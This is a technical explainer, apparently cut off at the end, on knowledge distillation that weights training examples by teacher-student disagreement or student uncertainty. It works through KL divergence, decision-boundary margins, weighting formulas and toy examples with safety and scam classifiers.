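# Weighting knowledge distillation toward a classifier's decision boundary

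## What is knowledge distillation, and where is a classifier's decision boundary?

Knowledge distillation trains a small machine-learning model, the student, to copy the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. Engineers use it when the teacher is accurate but too slow or expensive to run for every user. The ordinary procedure, called uniform distillation, gives every training example the same weight. Several variants try to improve the student where it is weakest by giving extra weight to some examples, mostly those on which the student and teacher disagree or the student's output is close to undecided.

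Both models are classifiers. Each takes an input, such as an image or a message, and assigns a probability to every class on a fixed list. Language models fit this description too, because at each position in a text they assign a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next.

### The distillation loss

An ordinary training label names one class, while the teacher's output is a soft label, which gives a probability for every class. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) gave the method its name and standard form in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They use handwritten digits to explain the value of soft labels. A teacher may give one image of a 2 a probability of one in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7, and give another 2 the reverse. Those ratios carry information about which 2s look like 3s. But the probabilities are so close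 to zero that they barely affect training.

Temperature is the remedy. A classifier first computes a raw number for each class, the logit zᵢ, and then converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature, normally 1. A higher T flattens the probabilities, making the small ones large enough to affect training. The teacher and student use the same high temperature during training, and the student uses T = 1 afterwards.

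The student's loss on an example is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the teacher's probabilities p to the student's probabilities q:

KL(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ)

The KL divergence is zero when the teacher's and student's probabilities match and grows as they differ more. Hinton and colleagues wrote the loss as a cross-entropy, −Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) points out that at T = 1 this equals the KL divergence up to a constant. The constant is the teacher's entropy, which the student cannot change, so training is the same with either formula. The two still differ as measures of disagreement on a single example. If teacher and student both answer 0.5, the cross-entropy is 0.69 and the KL divergence is zero.

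Suppose a teacher gives a message a probability of 0.9 of being harmful and the student gives it 0.6. The KL divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23. The gradient on the student's "harmful" logit is q − p = −0.3, so a training step raises that logit, and the gradient falls to zero once the student's probability reaches 0.9. A hard label of 1 would give a gradient of −0.4 and would keep raising the student's probability past 0.9. At T = 2 the odds are replaced by their square roots, so the teacher's 9 to 1 becomes 3 to 1, a probability of 0.75, and the student's 0.6 becomes 0.55. With two classes there is only one wrong answer, so the soft label adds only a degree of confidence to the verdict, and nothing like the information about 3s and 7s.

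Gradients from soft labels shrink in proportion to 1/T², so Hinton and colleagues multiply that part of the loss by T². They also add a smaller term for the true label where one exists. In *Rethinking Selective Knowledge Distillation*, Tavor, Ebenspanger and colleagues (2026) still start from a weighted sum of KL divergence and true-label cross-entropy, averaged over the positions in a text.

On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Hinton's large network made 67 test errors, and a smaller network trained on ordinary labels made 146. Training the smaller network on the large network's soft labels at T = 20 reduced its errors to 74. For a student with only 30 units per layer, temperatures between 2.5 and 4 worked best. Hinton and colleagues took this as strong evidence that a student much too small to capture everything the teacher has learned can gain by ignoring the least likely classes.

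### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of distance

A two-class safety classifier outputs a risk score, which is its estimated probability that an input belongs to the harmful class. An operator picks a threshold and flags every input that scores above it. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the verdict changes, which in this case are the inputs that score exactly at the threshold. With more classes, the boundary between two neighbouring classes is where their scores are equal.

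The right threshold depends on how serious each kind of error is, though many people assume it is 0.5. *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers* (Lewis and Gale, 1994) gives the rule from decision theory. If a false alarm has loss a and a miss has loss m, flagging has the lower expected loss whenever the probability of harm exceeds a/(a + m). If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 0.1. Entropy, the usual measure of student uncertainty, is still highest for a message with probability 0.5, which is far from the boundary, and is much lower for a message with probability 0.11, which is almost on it.

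Margin is the distance from an example to the boundary, and there are two ways to measure it. In score, it is the gap between the risk score and the threshold, or with many classes the gap between the two largest logits. In input space, it is the size of the smallest change to the input that alters the verdict. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, write it as

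d(x) = inf{‖δ‖ : ŷ(x + δ) ≠ ŷ(x)}

where ŷ is the predicted class and δ the change. Anyone can read the score margin off the output. Nobody can compute the input margin exactly for a deep network, so researchers estimate it by attacking the model.

An example can have a large score margin and a tiny input margin. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows why with a linear classifier, which multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. If the classifier has n inputs and weights of average size m, shifting every input by ε in the direction that lowers the score changes the total by εmn. With 10,000 inputs and weights of 0.01, shifting each input by only 0.05 moves the logit by 5, enough to take a probability from 0.95 down to 0.11. In the paper's experiment, a linear model that separated 3s from 7s with 1.6% error had 99%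 error after such a shift. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes the best-known image of this kind, which was not close to the boundary before or after the change in terms of score. A classifier labelled it "panda" at 57.7% and, after a change invisible to people, "gibbon" at 99.3%.

How closely the two distances agree depends on the model. Ngnawé and colleagues took classifiers trained to resist attack, ranked 10,000 test images by estimated input margin, and compared that ranking with the ranking by logit margin. For most models the two rankings agreed well, with correlations of up to 0.86, but for two models the correlation was weak. In a classifier without such training, practically every example lies close to the boundary in input space, whatever its score. A weighting scheme that favors examples with scores near the threshold therefore favors those nearest the boundary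 in input space only in some models.

The word "risk" is also ambiguous. In safety work, a risk estimate is usually the predicted probability of harm. In statistics, risk is the average error a model makes over the data, as in the "structural risk minimization" of *Support-Vector Networks* (Cortes and Vapnik, 1995), so a risk estimate for one example may mean a guess at the model's loss on it. The two estimates can rank examples in opposite orders. A harmful message with a risk score of 0.98 has a loss of only 0.02, while one with a risk score of 0.02 has a loss of 3.9. A rule that gives "more weight to high-risk examples" would favour the first message if risk means the probability of harm, and the second if it means loss. Calling the probability a risk score and the average error an expected loss avoids this ambiguity.

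### Good on average, weak in places

One reason to weight examples unequally is that a student can have high average agreement with its teacher and still disagree on most inputs of one type. For example, if the student agrees with the teacher on 97% of messages, and the other 3% all belong to a type that makes up 4% of traffic, the student disagrees on three quarters of the messages of that type.

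Students do not always match their teachers. Stanton and colleagues distinguish fidelity, how closely a student matches its teacher, from accuracy on new data. They measure fidelity by how often the two models agree on the top class and by the average KL divergence. On an easy digit task with plenty of data, the models agreed on more than 99% of inputs. Agreement was far lower on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, even though the student had the same architecture as its teacher and could in principle have copied it perfectly. As the researchers added training data in the CIFAR-100 experiment, the student matched its teacher more closely but became less accurate, so a gap between the two models is not always a fault in the student.

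Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2021), in *Teacher's pet*, measured how distillation's gains and losses are spread across classes. On ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, distillation between two networks of the same size raised average accuracy by 0.4 points but lowered accuracy on the ten worst classes by 2.6. On plain CIFAR-100, however, the average rose by 1.9 points and the worst class by 3.3. Where distillation did harm, they traced it to classes on which the teacher was confidently wrong. This is a problem for any plan to make the student follow the teacher more closely where the teacher is weak.

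Some regional failures can be fixed without retraining. Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the student's training data, and the student made 206 test errors, 133 of them on the 1,010 3s. They then raised only the constant that the network adds to its logit for "3", and the total fell to 109 errors, with 14 on 3s. The student had already learned to tell 3s from other digits using only the soft labels on those other digits, but its boundary was in the wrong place. A method that reweights training examples should outperform this kind of simple correction before it gets much credit.

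Concentrating on the boundary is an older idea than distillation. The support-vector machine of Cortes and Vapnik separates two classes with the surface that leaves the widest margin between them. In the separable case, only the training points nearest to that surface, called support vectors, determine its position. Heo, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Knowledge Distillation with Adversarial Samples Supporting Decision Boundary*, cite this work as their reason for training students on examples close to the teacher's boundary. The analogy is loose because every example with a nonzero gradient moves the parameters of a deep network.

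The other two precursors come from active learning, the study of which examples are worth paying a person to label. In uncertainty sampling, Lewis and Gale repeatedly requested labels for the examples that their current classifier scored closest to 0.5. On a collection of newswire headlines, this reduced the number of labels needed for a given level of performance by a factor of up to 500. Query by committee, an earlier method, trains several classifiers on the same data and requests labels for examples on which they disagree. In *Query by Committee*, Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky showed for two simple models that error falls exponentially with the number of labels chosen this way, but much more slowly when the examples are chosen at random.

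Committee-based active learning looks for examples on which several students disagree and only then gets the teacher's label, whereas distillation can compare a single student with the teacher's existing output. The theory also assumes that some student can match the teacher perfectly, which a small student often cannot do. Finally, active learning reduces the number of labels needed, but a teacher model can produce labels easily, so the 500-fold figure doesn't indicate how much reweighting can improve distillation.

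### Four kinds of hard example

"Hard" examples and "boundary" examples are different, though writers on the subject often treat them as the same. In a hypothetical case, a scam filter with a threshold of 0.5 receives four messages, all of which are scams.

| Message | Teacher's score | Student's score | KL divergence | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A familiar scam in a language rare in the student's data | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.41 | Near the student's boundary |
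| An ambiguous request with one phrase typical of scams | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.69 | Near the teacher's boundary |
| A good imitation of a bank's house style | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.76 | Student and teacher disagree |
| A new trick that neither model has met | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | Student is wrong |

In the table, the models disagree only when they give opposite verdicts, so each message belongs to just one kind. Under the KL measure, the rare-language scam and the ambiguous request also count as disagreements, because one model's score is close to the shared threshold and the other's is far from it, which means the scores differ. Student uncertainty and KL divergence will therefore often pick out the same examples.

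Extra weight affects the student differently on each message. It moves the student toward the right answer on the rare-language scam. On the ambiguous request it lowers the student's confidence, which may or may not be an improvement. On the bank imitation it moves a correct student toward the teacher's wrong answer. The new trick gets no extra weight from either signal, because the models agree and the student's output is far from the threshold. Only a true label would show that both models are wrong, and distillation often runs on unlabelled data. Heo and colleagues had labels, and avoided the bank-imitation problem by starting only from examples that both models classified correctly. They then preferred those on which the models' outputs differed most, but their filter also excluded every example the student got wrong.

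### Three senses of robustness

Claims that such weighting makes a student "robust" can refer to three properties. Adversarial robustness concerns inputs that someone has altered slightly to cause an error. Researchers usually measure it by robust accuracy, the share of test examples that a classifier still gets right under a stated attack, with a stated limit on how much the attack can change each input. Ngnawé and colleagues, for instance, use AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of strong attacks, and let it change each colour value of a pixel by at most 8/255 of the full range. Ordinary accuracy is a poor guide to adversarial robustness, as the linear model for 3s and 7s showed.

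A classifier is robust to shifted data if it stays accurate on inputs that no attacker has altered but that come from a different mix than the training set, such as new slang, a new language or a class that has become more common. Hinton's student was tested on shifted data in this sense, because the test set contained 3s and its training set did not.

Worst-group robustness is how well a classifier performs on the group of inputs where it does worst, even when the data have not shifted. Lukasik and colleagues measure it by the largest error rate in any group, or by the average over the few worst groups. On the UCI Adult dataset of census records, distillation raised overall accuracy by 3.1 points, but accuracy fell by 5.9 points for Asian men and 2.4 for Black women. The measure depends on the choice of groups, and it misses any region of poor performance that no group captures.

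## How are disagreement and uncertainty turned into sample weights?

A weighting method gives each training example a score, such as the gap between teacher and student, and uses that score to scale the example's loss. If ℓᵢ is the distillation loss on example i and wᵢ is its sample weight, the student minimises

L = Σᵢ wᵢℓᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ

Uniform distillation sets every wᵢ to 1, while selection sets some weights to 1 and the rest to 0. Only the ratios between weights matter, because the formula divides by the total weight. For a language model, an example can be a whole text or a single position in a text, and Tavor and colleagues use weights of 1 and 0 for both.

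### Uniform distillation already follows disagreement

Take a two-class classifier with teacher score p and student score q, where the student computes q from its logit z as q = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The derivative of the loss KL(p‖q) with respect to q is

(1 − p)/(1 − q) − p/q = (q − p) / (q(1 − q))

and the derivative of q with respect to z is q(1 − q). Multiplying them cancels the factor q(1 − q) and leaves q − p, the gradient on the logit in the earlier worked example. Each example's effect is proportional to the gap between the scores. Uniform distillation therefore gives equal weights but unequal influence.

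In *Active Bias*, Chang, Learned-Miller and McCallum (2017) derive the equivalent result for ordinary labels in logistic regression, where the gradient is proportional to one minus the probability of the correct class. They conclude that methods that pick examples by gradient size are in effect picking difficult examples, and so are vulnerable to outliers.

A sample weight multiplies a gradient that is already proportional to the disagreement, p − q. If the weight is |p − q|, the size of the gradient becomes proportional to (p − q)², so an example with half the disagreement has a quarter of the influence.

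Five hypothetical messages show the effect. All five are harmful, and the filter's threshold is 0.5.

| Message | Teacher's score p | Student's score q | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | 0.97 | Both models are confident and right |
| B | 0.70 | 0.40 | The student narrowly misses it |
| C | 0.95 | 0.05 | The student misses it with confidence |
| D | 0.52 | 0.50 | Both models are undecided |
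| E | 0.05 | 0.60 | The student is right and the teacher is wrong |

The gradients on the logit have sizes 0.01, 0.30, 0.90, 0.02 and 0.55, totaling 1.78. Without any weighting, C accounts for 51% of the total, E for 31% and B for 17%. How far the student's parameters move also depends on how strongly they affect the logit for each message. E pushes the score down, while the other four push it up.

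### Measures of disagreement

The simplest measure of disagreement is the absolute gap between the risk scores, |p − q|. It lies between 0 and 1, and it is the same for scores of 0.50 and 0.52 as for scores of 0.97 and 0.99.

KL divergence gives those two gaps different values and has no upper limit. Scores of 0.999 and 0.001 have a gap of 0.998 and a divergence of 6.9. When the gap is small, KL(p‖q) is approximately (p − q)²/(2q(1 − q)), so using it as a weight makes the gradient grow roughly as the cube of the gap.

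The KL divergence also depends on the order of the two models. The forward divergence, KL(p‖q), is large when the student assigns almost no probability to a label that has substantial probability under the teacher, while the reverse divergence, KL(q‖p), is large when the student assigns substantial probability to a label that has almost none under the teacher. For C both are 2.65, because the two scores are symmetric around 0.5. For E the forward divergence is 0.70 and the reverse is 1.14, because the student gives "harmful" a probability of 0.60 and the teacher gives it 0.05.

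The direction matters more when the divergence is the training loss and not just a score. The gradient of the reverse divergence on the student's logit is

q(1 − q) × [ln(q/(1 − q)) − ln(p/(1 − p))]

With reverse KL, q(1 − q) does not cancel, so a student that is confidently wrong gets a much weaker correction. In the five-message example, switching the loss from forward to reverse KL cuts C's share of the gradient from 51% to 20% and raises E's from 31% to 57%. A uniform reverse-KL loss therefore already behaves much like a forward-KL loss weighted by student uncertainty. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) also describes reverse KL as mode-seeking, which means that with many classes, a student can reduce the loss by settling on one of the answers to which the teacher assigns high probability. In the paper's experiments, the student's top predictions kept changing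 during training where the teacher's entropy was high.

Two symmetric measures avoid the choice of direction. The Jensen-Shannon divergence averages the KL divergence of each model from the midpoint of the two, and it never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69. The Hellinger distance is

√(½ Σᵢ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)²)

and never exceeds 1. *LLM-Oriented Token-Adaptive Knowledge Distillation* (2025) compares several such measures as difficulty scores for tokens and settles on Hellinger distance, while *What to Distill* (2025) prefers KL for sampling images, by small margins. The best score need not be the same function as the training loss.

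He, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *DA-KD*, adjust the training set according to difficulty, which, as Tavor and colleagues report, they measure by the ratio of the student's loss to the teacher's:

r = CE(y, q) / CE(y, p)

Here y is the true label and CE is the cross-entropy, which for a harmful message is minus the logarithm of the model's risk score. The ratio is 58 for C, 2.6 for B, 1.5 for A, 1.06 for D and 0.17 for E. It is below 1 for E because the teacher's loss on that message is larger than the student's. Computing the ratio requires true labels. These are available for a language model trained on existing text, where the label is the next token, but not for a filter distilled on unlabelled messages.

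The ratio can also become very large for trivial reasons. If the teacher gives a harmful message 0.999 and the student gives it 0.98, the ratio is 20, far above B's, although the student's answer hardly needs correcting. The review *Using Knowledge Distillation to improve interpretable models in a retail banking context* (Biehler, Guermazi and Starck, 2022) describes a related weighting method for simple classifiers, SRatio, which gives extra weight to examples that are easy for the teacher and hard for the student.

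### Measures of student uncertainty

Student entropy, for two classes, is

H(q) = −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q)

Entropy reaches its maximum, ln 2, at q = 0.5. Dividing it by the logarithm of the number of classes puts it on a scale from 0 to 1, which gives 1.00 for D, 0.97 for B and E, 0.29 for C and 0.19 for A.

Chang and colleagues use a simpler formula for closeness to the threshold. Their weight is proportional to q̄(1 − q̄) + ε, where q̄ is the average probability the network has given to the correct class each time it trained on the example. The small constant ε keeps every weight above zero. They point out that q̄(1 − q̄) multiplies a weight that favours easy examples (q̄) by one that favours hard examples (1 − q̄), so it is highest for examples in between. Multiplying q(1 − q) by 4 puts it on the same scale from 0 to 1 and gives C a weight of 0.19.

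Both formulas peak at 0.5, which is wrong for a filter with a different threshold. One remedy is to subtract the threshold's logit from the student's logit, convert the result back into a probability q′, and use 4q′(1 − q′) as the weight. At a threshold of 0.1, a message scored 0.11 gets a weight of almost 1, while one scored 0.5 gets 0.36.

Uncertainty can also show up over time. Chang and colleagues keep a record of the network's past predictions and weight each example by how much they vary:

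√(var + var²/(n − 1)) + ε

where var is the variance of the n stored probabilities. The second term under the root allows for error in the variance estimate, and it is largest when there are few predictions to go on. An example whose score has swung between 0.2 and 0.8 gets a high weight even if its latest score is 0.9. An example that the network always gets wrong with the same confidence gets a low one, which was the purpose, since such examples often have wrong labels.

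### What the weights do to the five messages

The table gives each message's share of the total gradient when the training loss is forward KL.

| Message | Uniform | Weighted by score gap | Weighted by forward KL | Weighted by 4q(1 − q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% |
| B | 17% | 7% | 2% | 29% |
| C | 51% | 67% | 84% | 17% |
| D | 1% | under 1% | under 1% | 2% |
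| E | 31% | 25% | 14% | 52% |

Weighting by disagreement concentrates training on C, a confident error far from the student's boundary. Narrow misses such as B lose influence, even though a small change in score would correct them. Weighting by uncertainty instead raises B's share and cuts C's to a third of what it was, so the student's worst error gets less weight than under uniform distillation.

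D is the closest of the five to the student's boundary and has the highest uncertainty weight, but it contributes only 2% of the gradient. This is because the models nearly agree on D, so its weight multiplies a very small difference.

E has the largest share of the weight under uncertainty weighting, even though the teacher is wrong about it. The weights depend only on p and q, so every number in the table would be the same if E were harmless and the teacher were right.

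### Combining two signals

Selecting training samples by disagreement or by uncertainty can give quite different sets. Tavor and colleagues found that the samples selected by KL and by the loss ratio overlapped by 46.7%, while those selected by student entropy overlapped by only 22.0% with the KL selection and 12.5% with the loss-ratio selection. They usually select 20% of samples, and two random selections of that size would share about a fifth of their members, so selection by student entropy seems almost independent of disagreement.

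Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026) explain in *TIP* why entropy alone cannot identify a student's confident mistakes. They study on-policy distillation, in which the student writes a text and the teacher scores each token. A confident student can have the same low entropy whether it is right or wrong, so any weight that starts from zero and rises with entropy gives almost nothing to either case. In their data, the student was confident and the teacher disagreed on only 3–15% of all tokens, while the student was confident and the teacher agreed on 40–47%.

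The obvious fix is to add the signals, and Tavor and colleagues test both KL plus student entropy and the loss ratio plus student entropy. But unlike entropy, KL has no upper bound, so a few large disagreements can determine the ranking by themselves. KL plus entropy is 2.65 + 0.20 for C and 0.00 + 0.69 for D.

Xu and colleagues first put both signals on a scale from 0 to 1. They clip the top 2% of entropy values in each batch, then subtract the minimum and divide by the range. With h for the rescaled entropy and δ for the rescaled divergence, their score is

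s = h + δ − hδ = 1 − (1 − h)(1 − δ)

This "soft-OR" is high if either signal is high. If the five messages are the whole batch and nothing is clipped, B, C, D and E all score above 0.96, and A scores near zero. The formula raises C's score as intended, but it also gives a top score to D, on which the student has nothing to learn. The argument for emphasizing confident errors is also weakened by a mismatch in the loss. The calculation showing that such tokens can have a large gradient uses forward KL, but the training loss is reverse KL, which gives confident errors a smaller gradient.

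A product is high only if both signals are high. Su, Tseng and colleagues (2023), in *EA-KD*, combine the teacher's entropy H_T with the student's entropy H_S:

w = ½ H_T (1 + H_S/log C)

where C is the number of classes. The teacher's entropy sets the weight, and the student's can at most double it. If the teacher is certain, the weight is zero whatever the student thinks. At temperature 1 this gives message B 43% of the gradient, C 28% and E 26%. (Su and colleagues compute the entropies at temperature 3, which makes the weights less extreme.)

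They argue that uniform distillation neglects examples on which the teacher's predictions are uncertain. Suppose an untrained student spreads its probability evenly over 100 classes. The KL divergence is ln 100, or about 4.6, when the teacher puts all its probability on one class, and zero when the teacher's output is also uniform. The calculation is correct, but a divergence of zero means the student already matches the teacher, and the loss stays zero however large the weight. The weight can therefore help only on examples between these extremes.

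Li, Nag and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Less*, take the opposite view of teacher entropy. They distil a large language model into a small text classifier using unlabelled data and the teacher's top label, and favour examples on which the teacher is confident and the student is not. They measure teacher confidence as the probability of the teacher's top class, and student uncertainty as the entropy of the student's prediction. They keep only examples that pass a threshold on each signal, and weight them by the sum of the two signals, each divided by its batch total.

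With simple batch averages as the thresholds, only E of the five messages passes both tests, because the teacher's wrong answer has high confidence and the student is close to the boundary. C fails because the student's confidence is too high. The example is contrived, and Li and colleagues found that their teacher was usually more accurate where it was more confident. But a confidence test removes only the errors the teacher makes with low confidence.

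### From scores to training batches

Continuous weighting is one of several ways to turn a score into a training rule. It keeps every example and scales its loss according to its score, which preserves the differences between scores but saves no computation on examples with tiny weights.

Top-k selection keeps the k% of examples with the highest scores and gives them equal weight. Rescaling the scores makes no difference as long as their order stays the same. Equal weighting can waste places on examples that contribute almost nothing, such as D when a filter keeps the two most uncertain of the five messages. A rule that keeps 20% of each batch also keeps 20% of an easy batch. Tavor and colleagues test an alternative that stores recent entropy values in a queue and uses them to set one threshold for all batches.

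The thresholds of Li and colleagues move with the student. At step t the overall threshold for uncertainty is

τₜ = λτₜ₋₁ + (1 − λ) × (average uncertainty in the batch)

with λ between 0 and 1, so the threshold falls as the student becomes more certain. They then scale it for each class by the average uncertainty of the examples that the teacher puts in that class. A class that the student finds easy gets a lower threshold, which helps keep it in the training data.

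Random sampling draws example i with probability P(i) = wᵢ/Σⱼwⱼ and applies no further weight. The expected loss of one draw, or of the average over several draws, is Σᵢ P(i)ℓᵢ, which equals the weighted loss. Sampling and weighting therefore have the same objective, but sampling adds noise and requires computing the loss only on the drawn examples. With weights of 4q(1 − q), message C makes up 6% of the draws and message D 31%.

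Some sampling methods also divide each drawn loss by P(i), which makes the expected loss equal to the uniform loss. This correction can reduce noise in the gradient, but it removes the extra emphasis on average, so a method that uses it no longer tests whether hard examples should have more influence. Tavor and colleagues suspect that under proportional sampling, a few positions with extreme entropy, often near the start of a text, can take up much of the budget. They suggest raising the entropies to a power below 1 to flatten the distribution, or reserving part of the budget for top-k selection.

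A curriculum changes the selection as training proceeds, usually from easy to hard. Tavor and colleagues test one that always uses 20% of positions but shifts gradually from low to high student entropy. The curriculum in *Being Strong Progressively!* (2025) ranks examples once by how closely the student's answer matches the reference answer and once by the student's cross-entropy. Each example's score is Σ 1/(k + rank), summed over the two rankings, where k is a constant. Training starts with the easiest group and adds a harder one at each stage until all the data is included. Zhang and Liu (2026) choose a new subset for each epoch from a difficulty profile and adjust the mixture of teacher and student outputs in the target to match. Even if a curriculum ranks examples the same way as top-k selection, early in training it leaves out the examples that top-k would keep.

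### A training loop

A typical loop for continuous weights goes as follows.

1. Run the student on a batch, and the teacher too if the signal needs it, and record the scores p and q.
2. Compute a raw weight wᵢ for each example from those scores.
3. Treat each weight as a constant, so that no gradient passes through it.
4. Divide the weights by their batch average, so that they average 1.
5. Cut any weight above a cap c down to c.
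6. Mix with the uniform loss by replacing each weight vᵢ with (1 − α) + αvᵢ, where α lies between 0 and 1.
7. Multiply the losses by the weights, update the student, and refresh the scores as it changes.

Step 3 prevents the student from reducing its loss by changing the weight. If the code lets gradients through, the product rule gives

d(wℓ)/dz = w(dℓ/dz) + ℓ(dw/dz)

For message C with the weight 4q(1 − q), the first term is 0.19 × (−0.90), or −0.17, which on its own would raise the student's score toward the teacher's. The second is 2.65 × 0.17, or +0.45. The total is +0.28, so the training step lowers a score that is already far too low. As q approaches zero, the weight falls faster than the loss grows, so the student can bring the weighted loss toward zero by becoming more confident in the wrong answer.

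A weight of |p − q| does not allow this shortcut, because it reaches zero only when the models agree. Letting gradients through the weight would still change the loss function. Tavor and colleagues compute student entropy with gradients switched off, and Chang and colleagues avoid the problem by taking weights from stored predictions.

Even with the gradient stopped, the student can become confident in an error for other reasons. The sample's uncertainty weight then falls at the next refresh, and the error gets little correction. Mixing in the uniform loss keeps every weight at or above 1 − α.

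Step 4 normalises the weights to keep the step size comparable with uniform distillation. The weights |p − q| average 0.36 over the five messages, so without this step the weighted run would also have a much lower effective learning rate, and a comparison could not separate that effect from the effect of weighting. Chang and colleagues keep the average at 1 for this reason. After normalising, C's weight is 2.5. A cap of 2 and an even mix with the uniform loss reduce it to 1.5. C then contributes 58% of the gradient, compared with 51% under uniform distillation and 67% under full weighting. The cap pulls the average slightly below 1, so some implementations may need to normalise again.

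The scores of an untrained student mean little, so the loop usually needs a period of training with uniform weights first. Chang and colleagues warn that early weighting can emphasise the wrong examples, since a badly placed initial boundary may run close to outliers. Their uniform period ranged from 2 of 80 epochs on MNIST to 90 of 150 on CIFAR-100.

The interval between weight updates is a compromise. *DDK* (2024) weights whole domains of text, and lengthening the interval from 50 to 1,000 steps improved its results. *DDK* argues that very frequent updates give the student too little time to learn from one set of weights, while very rare updates leave the weights out of date. Weights on single examples may behave differently.

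### What each signal costs

If the student trains on every example, weighting by disagreement or entropy takes almost no extra computation, because the loss already requires both models' outputs. Xu and colleagues use the loss on each token directly as their divergence score.

Student entropy and closeness to the threshold need only the student's output, so they can be used to choose which messages to send to the teacher and avoid running it on the rest. The gap, KL and the loss ratio need the teacher's output before selection starts, and the ratio also needs a label. Tavor and colleagues spent about two hours scoring with student entropy, and roughly nine with the signals that needed both models.

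Storing the teacher's outputs can remove much of that difference. A fixed teacher needs to score each message only once, and a two-class filter requires storing only one number per message. Storage is harder for language models because the full output over a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes about 200 kilobytes at every position. Tavor and colleagues reduce this to 192 bytes by storing 64 sampled tokens. Storage does not help in on-policy distillation because the student generates new text throughout training, which the teacher has to score.

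Selecting positions within a text saves less than selecting whole texts, because the teacher must still process the full text to produce an output at any position. Skipping the other positions saves only the last stage of computation and the memory for its results.

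## Why would reweighting change what the student learns?

If a student can match its teacher on every input, its best solution is the same under any positive weights. With pᵢ and qᵢ for the teacher's and student's outputs on example i, and wᵢ for its weight, the proof takes two lines:

Σᵢ wᵢ KL(pᵢ‖qᵢ) ≥ 0, because no term can be negative

Σᵢ wᵢ KL(pᵢ‖qᵢ) = 0 only if qᵢ = pᵢ for every i

A student that matches the teacher on every message has zero loss whatever the weights are, even if an error on one message counts a hundred times as much as the same error on another. If the loss also includes the true label, the best output for each message is a mixture of that label and the teacher's output, and the weights still don't affect it.

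Reweighting can therefore matter only if something keeps the student from that solution. The student may be too small to represent it, the data may be too scarce or noisy to determine it, or training may end before the student reaches it.

### When the student is too small

*Scaffolding a Student to Instill Knowledge* (Kag, Acar and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the capacity gap with a toy problem. Each input is a number from 0 to 9. Inputs in [2,3] and [5,7] are blue, and the rest are red. The teacher can mark two intervals as blue and makes no errors, but the student can mark only one.

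The effect of weights is easy to calculate in a variant where inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 9. Suppose inputs in [2,3] have weight w and all others have weight 1.

| Student marks | Inputs it gets wrong | True error | Weighted length of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| [5,7] | [2,3] | 1/9 | w |
| [2,7] | [3,5] | 2/9 | 2 |
| [2,3] | [5,7] | 2/9 | 2 |

With equal weights the best choice is [5,7], which misses [2,3]. Weighting by disagreement then raises the weight of [2,3]. Once w exceeds 2, the student can lower its weighted error by switching to [2,7] or [2,3], and its true error doubles. (The table counts wrong verdicts. With KL divergence as the loss, the switch could come at a different weight.)

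Updating the weights does not solve the problem. After a switch to [2,3], the student's errors lie in [5,7], so that interval gets the extra weight and becomes the best choice again. The same happens after a switch to [2,7]. A student retrained fully after each update would alternate between solutions indefinitely unless a cap kept the relative weight below 2.

The same switch is an improvement if the weights reflect how much harm each error does. Suppose blue inputs are harmful messages and a miss does three times as much harm as a false alarm. Marking [5,7] then does 3 units of harm, marking [2,7] does 2, and marking [2,3] does 6. A weight of 3 on all blue inputs leads the student to [2,7], which is what the operator wants. Weights can also correctly reflect an expected change in the data, such as an increase in messages of the [2,3] type. Disagreement measures neither the harm an error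 does nor the future mix of inputs.

Kag and colleagues, by contrast, give hard examples less weight. A small extra network, the guide, takes the teacher's internal features as input and outputs a number g between 0 and 1. Their method adds g to the student's probability for the teacher's top classes, which changes the loss on those classes from −Σ p log q to −Σ p log(q + g). If the teacher puts all its probability on one class, this multiplies the gradient by q/(q + g). With q = 0.01 and g = 0.9, the factor is about 0.01, which is in effect a sample weight near zero. A budget limits how much the guide can add.

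In the interval problem, the guide learned to discount [2,3]. The student then reached the best of three solutions in 90 of 100 runs, compared with 3 under plain distillation. That contrast probably overstates the benefit. Kag and colleagues sampled both classes equally, which gives each blue input twice the weight of a red one. At that ratio the top two solutions, [5,7] and [2,7], have the same expected error, 1/6, so the reported difference between them, 87% versus 83% accuracy, may be partly chance. The guided student ended at the third, clearly worse solution, with 67% accuracy, in 9 runs, compared with 30 under plain distillation.

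### When training ends early

Weights can help a student that has enough capacity but little time. Suppose 1% of a filter's training messages belong to a rare type of scam. The teacher scores them 0.95, the student starts at 0.05, and one of the student's parameters sets the logit for these messages and no others. Each step of gradient descent raises that logit by

learning rate × 0.01 × (0.95 − q)

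With uniform weights and a learning rate of 0.1, the student needs about 4,200 steps to raise its score for these scam messages, which make up 1% of the data, to 0.5. If they have ten times the weight of the other messages, and the weights average 1, it needs about 460 steps, and learning on the rest of the data slows by only 8%. If training stops at 2,000 steps and the threshold is 0.5, the uniformly weighted student misses every scam of this type, while the reweighted student catches them all. With enough further training, both students' scores for these messages reach 0.95.

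Training can also get stuck at a poor solution. In another toy problem from Kag and colleagues, a very small student has to separate six clusters of points into three classes, and a perfect solution exists. The student found it in 6 of 100 runs with ordinary labels, 57 with plain distillation and 97 with the guide. The guide gave hard examples less influence, which made the student more likely to reach the best solution without changing what that solution was.

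### Why the effect fades in large networks

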